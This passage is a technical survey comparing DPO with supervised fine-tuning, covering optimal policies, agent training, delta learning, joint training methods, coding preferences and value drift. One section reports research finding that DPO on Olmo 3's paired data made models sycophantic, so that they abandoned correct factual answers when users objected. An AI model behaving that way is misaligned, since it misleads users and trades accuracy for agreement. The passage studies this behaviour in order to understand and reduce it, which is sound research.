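Once the policy moves, the SFT gradient becomes $\pi - q$ and shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the demonstrators. If the rejected answers still come from the old model, only the weights on the pairs can bring the DPO gradient to zero. When the policy gives the date 90% of the time, the SFT gradient is zero, but the DPO gradient is still −0.0089, nearly nine-tenths of its initial size.

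A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows where it would stop. Let one distribution, $\pi_w$, produce the chosen answers and another, $\pi_l$, independently produce the rejected ones. If a pair contains answers a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, so the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

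$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the reference policy writes the rejected answers, their distribution $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If β = 1, the two cancel and the optimal policy matches the demonstrators' distribution, which is also the target of SFT. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the parcel example includes the date 1.7 million times for each time it omits it, although the demonstrators omit it in a tenth of their replies.

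Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this arrangement in rounds. The demonstrations are always the chosen answers, the previous round's model writes the rejected ones, and that model is also the reference policy. If the model matches the demonstrators, both answers in a pair have the same distribution and there is nothing left to learn, so SPIN has the same fixed point as SFT. However, it may not settle there. If each round minimised the loss exactly at β = 0.1, the model would overshoot the demonstrators' log-odds by nine times its original distance from them, and the next round would overshoot in the opposite direction. SPIN therefore depends on stopping each round well before the loss reaches its minimum.

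Sampling new rejected answers throughout training keeps DPO closer to SFT. For small β, Pan and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The factor β/2 is the same as in Chen and Yuille's result, but the match now continues beyond the first step. The push against the rejected answers continues to cancel on average, as in Pan and colleagues' earlier comparison with further SFT, and small changes in the weights produce the KL term.

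### Training agents on their own likely mistakes

Agentic-DPO applies this idea to agents, models that complete a task over several turns by calling tools or clicking on web pages. Its training data are expert trajectories, which record the situation and the expert's action at each step. Chen and Yuille first run SFT on these and freeze the result as the reference policy. Then, at each expert step, the current model generates four possible actions. The method discards any that are unreadable or equivalent to the expert's action, and uses the most probable remaining action as the rejected answer. If none remains, training skips that step.

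The agent never carries out the rejected action, so the method needs no simulated environment or reward model. Training minimises the DPO loss plus an SFT term with λ = 0.5, and the model proposes new actions in each of five rounds. Chen and Yuille also rewrite each example in several formats, such as with renamed tools, so that the model learns the decision rather than its wording. Some of the rewritten histories contain an earlier mistake and its correction.

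Always using the model's most likely mistake as the rejected action breaks the exact match with SFT. Suppose the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, one mistake 0.3 and another 0.2. SFT lowers the scores of the two mistakes in the ratio 3 to 2, while DPO lowers only the score of the more likely one. Chen and Yuille prove that a small first step still moves the model towards the expert, but the preference term contains information that SFT lacks.

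The method was tested on StableToolBench, where agents choose and call tools; on τ-bench retail, where they serve a simulated customer; and on Mind2Web, where they operate web pages. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three runs. ETO is a form of DPO that compares whole trajectories, and GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that runs the agent in the environment.

| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
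|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewritten examples | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Imitating rewritten examples accounts for 13.7 of the 15.6 points that Agentic-DPO gains over SFT on StableToolBench, but only 2.1 of 19.7 on τ-bench. Another baseline, SFT with a modified loss and no rejected answers, reached 33.0% on τ-bench, so better imitation can achieve more than half of the gain there. Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied on τ-bench, but an Agentic-DPO training step uses 1.6 times the resources of an SFT step, and a GRPO step uses 13.6 times. Chen and Yuille trained on released τ-bench trajectories and do not explain how they kept them separate from the test tasks. Any overlap would inflate the trained models' scores.

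Removing parts of the method shows how much it relies on imitation. The table gives StableToolBench scores for two smaller models.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| SFT with rewritten examples | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without the initial SFT stage | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the SFT term | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Without rewritten examples | 88.0 | 74.4 |

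Without the initial SFT stage, the models' actions were unreadable. When the preference stage omitted the SFT term, both models ended up about ten points worse than with SFT on rewritten examples. The SFT term is also much larger than the preference term in the loss. Chen and Yuille set β to 0.008, so at the start the preference term has a coefficient of 0.004, compared with 0.5 for the SFT term. An adjustment for length reduces the 0.004 further.

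Training skips the steps where the model proposes no distinct mistake, so the SFT term acts mostly on steps the model still gets wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra imitation on those steps. A fair control would run SFT on the same steps for just as long, without the rejected actions, but Chen and Yuille don't report one.

Other results suggest that the rejected actions do contribute. Chen and Yuille trained Qwen3.5-9B on a different set of tool-use examples and tested it on the live portion of BFCL, a separate benchmark. SFT lowered its score from 56.1 to 51.5, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2. The evidence on altered versions of StableToolBench is harder to use, because the paper gives two different scores, 81.1 and about 61, for the same SFT baseline. Agentic-DPO also learns only from situations in the expert trajectories, so it can't teach an agent to recover from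 unfamiliar situations that its own mistakes create.

### Whether chosen answers set a ceiling

Pan and colleagues take their theory to mean that a model can't become much better than the chosen answers it trains on. They built six datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of those answers' quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and scored every answer with a reward model. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO.

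| Chosen answers' mean score | Mean gap to rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate rises much more with the quality of the chosen answers than with the gap in score between chosen and rejected answers. With the same chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 adds only 0.8 points to the win rate. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen answers' mean score by 2.17 adds 8.7 points.

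The source of the rejected answers mattered more than their quality. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected answers that the model had written. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

These experiments show that improving the chosen answers produces better models, but they don't show that a model can't outperform the answers it learns to prefer. Pan and colleagues support that claimed limit with a theorem that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that appears in no pair. The theorem can't hold for a language model, which uses the same parameters for every answer. Even in the earlier softmax example, where each answer has a separate score, the unseen answer lost probability.

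### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced delta learning, the idea behind Olmo 3's preference pairs, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They tested the ceiling directly by training models on answers no better than the models' own.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Preferring two headings to three lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. DPO had learned whether to use more or fewer headings, but the pairs didn't show how many to use.

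They then applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The table compares each trained model with the model that wrote its chosen answers, by average score across 11 tests and by AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen writer, average | Trained model, average | Chosen writer, AlpacaEval 2 | Trained model, AlpacaEval 2 |
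|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 57.2 | – | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various stronger models | 63.0 | – | 32.8 |

All three models trained on weak pairs outperform the models that wrote their chosen answers, so the quality of those answers is not a strict ceiling on DPO. In the best case, the trained model scores twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the model that wrote its chosen answers. Its average score also matches that of the model trained on the original pairs, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgements.

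The effect has limits. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average on eight tests by only 0.4 points. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse and lowered the probability of both answers in each pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing answers much better than the model's own.

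They also explain the effect with a simplified model, a linear classifier whose accuracy depends on the angle between its parameter vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Moving the student along the difference between the teachers' unit vectors helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

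where $s$ measures how far the teachers' difference points towards the student's existing error. With cosines of 0.8 for the student, 0.6 for the chosen teacher and 0.4 for the rejected one, the left side is 0.072, so $s$ must be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $s$ is close to zero. But language models learn from similar text and may share errors, which makes the condition less certain for them than for random classifiers.

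### Whether the two results conflict

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint, so the difference in their results must come mainly from the data. The formula for DPO's optimum explains much of that difference. Suppose the model gives the delivery date in 70% of replies, while the writer of the chosen replies gives it in 60% and the writer of the rejected replies in 40%. SFT on the chosen replies would lower the model's rate to 60%. DPO at β = 1 would multiply the model's odds of giving the date by 2.25, raising its rate to 84%, higher than either writer's.

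If the model wrote the rejected replies, the same formula would give 60%, and the model could do no better than the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues' argument therefore holds when the rejected answers come from the current policy, but not when they come from a weaker model. This also explains how further SFT could harm Olmo 3 while DPO on the same chosen solutions helped. The *Olmo 3* team found that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. Few other openly available models wrote out their reasoning, so the team couldn't collect the usual variety of answers for a judge to rank, and instead paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one.

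Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers stop helping much once they reach the model's own level, whereas Pan and colleagues saw gains across their whole range. Some of Pan and colleagues' chosen answers may have been below that level, where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters, but this is hard to check because the two groups scored answers on different scales. They also used different tests: Pan and colleagues' largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests. As noted earlier, Qwen3 pairs failed to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which also shows that a large gap isn't always enough.

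### A trait that nobody labelled

If DPO learns the ratio between two writers, it should also pick up differences that have nothing to do with quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a difference in the data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model, about half of which pairs responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B. When they asked factual questions and objected to the correct answers, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

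The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs raised this to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The pairs reuse nine models, so they are not independent tests.

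The data contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations include a factual correction by the user, and the model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the effect didn't reduce it. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing both answers from a large pool of models, because a trait that separates one fixed pair of models is less likely to separate all the chosen answers from all the rejected ones. In Olmo 3's data, the half built this way produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

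## Training in sequence or with both losses at once

Developers with both demonstrations and preference pairs can run SFT and then DPO, minimise an SFT loss and a preference loss in a single stage as ORPO does, or skip the demonstrations and apply DPO directly to the pre-trained model.

### What the first stage supplies

Tunstall and colleagues ran an early test of skipping SFT in 2023 with Zephyr, a chat model they built on Mistral 7B. Applying DPO directly to the pre-trained model produced a poor chat model, much worse than the one trained with SFT alone. The model trained with SFT and then DPO performed best.

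In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found a similar problem in maths and called it a cold start. They trained the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples. When all of them were preference pairs, accuracy on GSM8K improved little. Using a tenth or less of the budget for demonstrations first improved the result by 15% to 20%.

One test problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, with the heels priced at $33 and $66. The pre-trained model answered $200 without any working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs alone, it wrote numbered lines but kept repeating the same wrong sum. After training on 1,000 demonstrations instead, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5. When those demonstrations were followed by 9,000 preference pairs, it reached the correct answer, $104.

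Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions are too far from what the pre-trained model writes, and that DPO penalises the departure. Lowering β, which weakens this penalty, helped slightly, which is consistent with their explanation. The form of the DPO loss may be another reason. A Llama model already fine-tuned on 1,000 maths demonstrations wrote both solutions in each pair, so most of them probably begin with "Step 1:". A shared opening cancels in the margin, so a model can't learn to begin that way from such pairs. In the boots example, the model trained only on pairs began its lines with "1:" instead.

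The first stage therefore teaches the model the answer format and makes reasonable answers likely enough that the preference pairs compare text the model might write. The way the pairs were made probably exaggerates the benefit, because a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations closely resembles the one that wrote them. A separate stage also matters less when the model can already answer in the right format. Pang and colleagues started from a chat model and found that an extra SFT stage made no difference once the loss included an SFT term.

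### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between the two stages. In more than 1,000 training runs, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 and the share of demonstrations from none to all. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school maths.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, results generally improved as the share of preference pairs grew, as long as some demonstrations remained. On every task except instruction-following, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. But in maths, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

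In these budgets, a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the maths data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011, so the price of 10,000 demonstrations would buy about 21,000 judgements. Published estimates for human work are closer together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a judgement. Under most of the simulated price ratios, the best use of a large budget was still to spend most of it on preferences after some initial SFT.

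The experiments hold the number of examples and passes over them constant, but not the computation. DPO takes more computation per example because a preference pair contains two answers and the reference policy has to score both. Every run used β = 0.1 and the same learning rates, although the best settings may depend on the split. In maths, the demonstrations used questions from GSM8K's training set, while the preference pairs used questions from another source. This gave SFT an advantage on the GSM8K test.

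### How a second stage can undo the first

A small amount of SFT can teach a format, but DPO may then erase other things the model learned from the demonstrations. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that any two-stage order has this weakness, because each stage minimises only its own loss.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has one parameter θ, an SFT loss of $\theta^2$ and a preference loss of $(\theta-2)^2$. SFT moves θ to 0, and preference training then moves it to 2, where the losses add up to 4. Minimising the sum would give θ = 1 and a total of 2. In this case, stopping preference training early would solve the problem, because θ passes through 1 on its way from 0 to 2.

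With two parameters, stopping early may not be enough. Let the losses be

$$f_{\text{SFT}} = u^2, \qquad f_{\text{pref}} = (u+v-2)^2$$

Both losses are zero at $u=0$, $v=2$, so the two goals don't conflict. The table shows a model that starts at $u=1$, $v=0$.

| Point in training | $u$ | $v$ | SFT loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
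| After SFT, then preference training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After training on the sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The preference loss depends only on $u+v$, so its gradient moves both parameters by the same amount. Changing $v$ alone would have been harmless, but the preference loss doesn't reflect that. The lowest total loss along the second stage's path is 0.8, so stopping early helps only in part. Alternating between SFT and preference training works better here, and the SFT loss after each preference stage falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.06.

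Fernando and colleagues prove that when DPO is followed by SFT, for some datasets the weighted sum of the two losses ends above its minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink however long both stages run. This holds for any fixed weights. Their proof uses one preference pair, one demonstration and a policy with a single parameter. DPO on the pair pushes the parameter down without limit, and SFT on the demonstration pushes it up without limit. With equal weights, the weighted sum is lowest when the parameter is −5, but training in sequence for long enough leaves the parameter above 0.

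The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but they may not be typical. It also covers the less common order, in which someone fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations. In the usual order, the DPO loss uses the SFT checkpoint as its reference. Fernando and colleagues argue that this can't prevent forgetting, because the preference data and the demonstrations cover different prompts. They found only inconclusive signs of direct conflict between their own two datasets.

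### Alternating between the losses

The obvious solution is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. When the demonstrations are separate from the preference pairs, this requires extra passes through the model and extra memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation and memory and use only one loss at each step.

The first, ALRIGHT, makes a random choice at every step. It takes a DPO step with probability $p$ and an SFT step otherwise, so the average update is the gradient of

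$$p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

A given $p$ corresponds to λ = $(1-p)/p$ in the combined loss, so $p = 0.75$ is equivalent to λ = 1/3. For a simplified policy with convex losses, the gap to the best weighted sum provably shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

The second method, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is above the lowest value that training on it alone can reach, multiplies the two gaps by $p$ and $1-p$, and updates the model on the loss with the larger result. If the DPO loss is 0.1 above its lowest value and the SFT loss is 0.3 above its own, equal weights lead to an SFT step. Finding the two lowest values takes two extra training runs. To save time, the experiments compared the losses only at every tenth step.

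The main test used Llama-3-8B, with demonstrations written by GPT-4 and preference pairs from Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those in the HH test set. The table gives win rates for three ways of splitting training between the two losses. The sequential runs began with SFT.

| Training | 25% DPO | 50% DPO | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
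| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

All three joint methods beat training in sequence by 19 to 31 points. The alternating methods took about as long as training in sequence, but the weighted sum took up to 58% longer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, every score was between 72.3 and 75.5. Fernando and colleagues' two methods each scored below training in sequence at one of the three settings, although they state that their methods consistently surpass the baselines on this test.

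The gap in win rates is too large to be noise, but the order of training may not be its only cause. Only the joint methods had a rule for stopping early. The sequential baseline also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both stages. Raghavendra and colleagues set the rate for DPO ten times lower, also using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. A high learning rate moves the model further from its SFT checkpoint, so this baseline probably forgot more than a carefully tuned one would.

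The sequential runs ended with DPO on HH data, so forgetting the preferences can't explain their low win rates on HH prompts. The models more likely forgot what they had learned from GPT-4's demonstrations, which a GPT-4 judge may have favoured. The comparison doesn't include a score for SFT alone, which would help to settle this.

Joint training doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues got poor results both from alternating SFT and DPO in large blocks and from minimising the two losses together. Alternating at every step avoids ignoring either loss for long, but it can't remove a conflict between the datasets.

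### SFT as a constraint

Minimising a weighted sum of the SFT and preference losses can worsen the fit to the demonstrations if the preference loss falls by enough. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats SFT as a constraint on preference training. It uses a form of bilevel optimisation, in which one minimisation problem is nested inside another.

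The method divides the parameters into two groups, the model's main weights $b$ and a set of LoRA adapters $a$. The lower-level problem minimises the SFT loss over the main weights, with the adapters held fixed. The upper-level problem minimises the DPO loss over the adapters, with the main weights set to the lower-level solution for each choice of adapters. Taken strictly, this ranks the two goals, because the DPO loss can only be used to choose between models whose main weights already fit the demonstrations as well as the adapters allow.

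Solving the lower-level problem again after every change to the adapters would be too slow, so Jian and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(a,b) + \lambda\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(a,b) - \min_{b'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(a,b')\Big)$$

This formula penalises only the part of the SFT loss that better main weights could remove, whereas a weighted sum would penalise all of it. If the SFT loss is 1.4 and the best main weights could reduce it to 1.3, the penalty is 0.1λ.

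The main weights get the same gradient as under a weighted sum, because the subtracted minimum doesn't depend on $b$. For the adapters, the subtraction removes most of the SFT gradient. The experiments estimate the minimum by taking a single SFT step from the current main weights, so the two SFT losses are almost equal and their gradients with respect to $a$ nearly cancel. The main weights are therefore trained on both the SFT and preference losses, but the adapters are trained almost entirely on the preference loss. Because λ is finite, the method still allows some trade-off between the SFT and preference losses.

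Jian and colleagues also add a penalty for pairs in which the rejected answer's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen answer's, the condition under which chosen answers can lose probability. Changing the penalty's weight made little difference to the results. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for two small models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
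| SFT, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then bilevel training | 49.3 | 54.4 |

DPO cancelled the whole gain from SFT in the Qwen model, while bilevel training added five points. Jian and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on a weighted sum of the two losses, which is the most relevant comparison. Adding an SFT term to DPO improved maths modestly but didn't consistently help on UltraFeedback, and bilevel training did better on both. However, they don't describe searching for the best weight on the SFT term, so a better-tuned sum might have matched bilevel training.

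The maths comparison with DPO is also uneven, partly because bilevel training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 3 × 10⁻⁶. The chosen solutions were the same ones the model had imitated during SFT, so bilevel training amounted to three more passes of imitation as well as preference training. No baseline used SFT for as long. On UltraFeedback the learning rates were equal, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate was 50.5% after DPO and 55.3% after bilevel training. A second judge's ratings gave win rates of 48.1% and 51.0%, respectively.

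### Coding tasks that gain from DPO

Whether a second stage is worth running may depend on the task. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* predicts that SFT is enough when tests can confirm that a solution is optimal, as when the only goal is code that passes every test. If the demonstration is already optimal, moving probability to other answers can only make the model worse. When the goal is efficiency, a program faster than the demonstration may exist, and the paper predicts that DPO after SFT will help the model find it.

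The experiment trained six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on solutions to programming problems. Correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure) counted as preferences with a checkable best answer. Efficiency, low complexity and conciseness counted as preferences without one. The experiment also tested a single-stage method, adaptive preference optimisation (APO), which minimises

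$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens. An average token log-probability of −1 gives α = 0.37, and −0.2 gives α = 0.82. Training therefore shifts from imitation to preferences as the model learns the solutions. With a fixed λ, by contrast, training drifts towards imitation.

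The scores in the table are averages over the six models. The "solved" columns give the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts passed every test and met the preference. The "share" columns give the percentage of correct programs that met the preference.

| Preference | Solved, SFT | Solved, SFT then DPO | Solved, APO | Share, SFT | Share, SFT then DPO | Share, APO |
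|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 16.9 | 16.0 | 15.5 | – | – | – |
| No code smells | 14.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 96.4 |
| Efficiency | 12.8 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 83.6 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| Low complexity | 15.1 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Conciseness | 11.6 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

The results fit the first half of the prediction well. Adding DPO after SFT didn't raise the number of correct solutions for any of the six models, and it lowered the number of clean solutions for all six. On a separate security test, the average was 86.8% after SFT and 87.0% after both stages.

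The evidence for the second half is weaker. DPO raised the share of correct programs that were efficient or concise, but in some cases the models solved fewer problems, which offset much of the gain. Training in sequence has the higher average on both measures only for conciseness. For low complexity, SFT alone solved more problems in five of the six models. DPO therefore seems to improve the style of correct programs more reliably than it increases the number of good solutions.

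APO solved more problems than the two-stage sequence on all three preferences without a checkable best answer, but by no more than one point on average. With 500 test problems, differences this small could easily be noise. APO has a clearer advantage in training time, taking 260 minutes on the efficiency task compared with 338 for the sequence.

SFT alone took only 134 minutes on that task. All the methods for a given preference used the same problems and solutions, but SFT didn't train on the rejected programs and had less than half the sequence's training time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the comparisons from that of longer training. SFT did better than the sequence on correctness with about a third of the training time, and on code smells with about an eighth, so the imbalance strengthens those two results.

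## What preference training changes in the model

In the coding experiments, adding DPO after SFT made correct programs more efficient or concise but rarely helped the models solve more problems. DPO seems to have changed which answers the models favoured while teaching them little new. Some researchers think this is all preference training does, while others think it can teach new behaviour, or that it works mainly by suppressing the rejected answers.

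Under the closed-form optimum, the difference between new and existing behaviour is a matter of degree. The optimum multiplies the odds of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, and a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the SFT model offers a refund for a late parcel once in a million replies. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.5 multiplies the odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so the model then offers a refund in about three-quarters of its replies. Customers would reasonably call this new behaviour, although the formula only shifted probability. Suppressing rejected answers also shifts probability, because what they lose has to go to other answers. Experiments can still measure how far each stage moves a behaviour and whether the earlier behaviour is recoverable afterwards.

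### Opinions after SFT and after preference training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured at which stage of training models acquire their opinions. The researchers selected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. The "drift" of a stance is the change in its average probability over a training stage.

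The models were pre-trained versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). SFT used either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive. Both runs used the same loss and model, so the data determined which opinion the model acquired.

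Bhatia and colleagues then used DPO, PPO or SimPO to train the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH. They conclude that preference training causes little or no drift, but their UltraFeedback results are less clear. DPO lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 0.10 to 0.13 on the three topics they list. SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had, and by 0.27 on climate change.

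Their explanation for the small drifts is still convincing. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take similar stances and differ in style or length. A pair of answers that agree about immigration provides little training signal to change the model's position on it.

### Pairs that differ in values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset labels the supportive answers as chosen, and the other reverses the labels. The table shows how much each method raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration.

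| Method | UltraFeedback | Synthetic pairs that favour support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

As the explanation predicts, DPO barely moved the model on ordinary data and moved it a long way on pairs that differ in values. The other two methods don't fit the explanation, because SimPO moved the model about as far on either dataset, and PPO moved it less on the synthetic pairs designed to change its opinion than on the ordinary data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, but the same penalty applied on UltraFeedback. The reward model fitted to the synthetic pairs may have been poor, or the runs may have started from different SFT models. The loss matters as well as the data, but these results don't show why.

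DPO training on supportive and opposing answers also made the model give fewer neutral answers, although few of the synthetic pairs contain them. The SFT model seldom opposed immigration, so most of the 0.53 gain in support must have come from neutral answers.

When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it, and opposition did not become the model's main stance. The paper gives a figure of 0.46 for this run but describes it as a change in support, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's gradient being strongest when the reference policy already finds the chosen answer likely. This doesn't match the DPO loss, which gives every pair a weight of one half at the start, whatever the reference policy's probabilities. They also state that a smaller β ties the model more closely to the reference policy,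 but in the derivation a smaller β lets the model move further from it.

A simpler explanation is that training multiplies odds. Suppose a model takes a side in every answer and supports immigration 80% of the time. If training triples the odds of support, support rises to 92%. If it triples the odds of opposition, opposition rises from 20% to 43%, which is a larger gain in percentage points but still a minority of answers.

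*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found a similar role for SFT in production models. The researchers applied only the SFT stage to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety evaluations, the results were close to those of the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families. Olmo 3 is a counterexample for at least one trait. As described earlier, DPO made it much more likely to give in to mistaken users.

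### Whether DPO removes a capacity

Even when preference training greatly changes a model's behaviour, the model may still be capable of the old behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They trained it to write less toxic text by applying DPO directly to the pre-trained model, with no SFT stage.

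They began by locating neurons that promote toxic words. In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons reads a hidden vector $x$ and adds to it

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which determines what it adds. The function $g$ turns the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into an activation. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, then selected the neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these value vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults.

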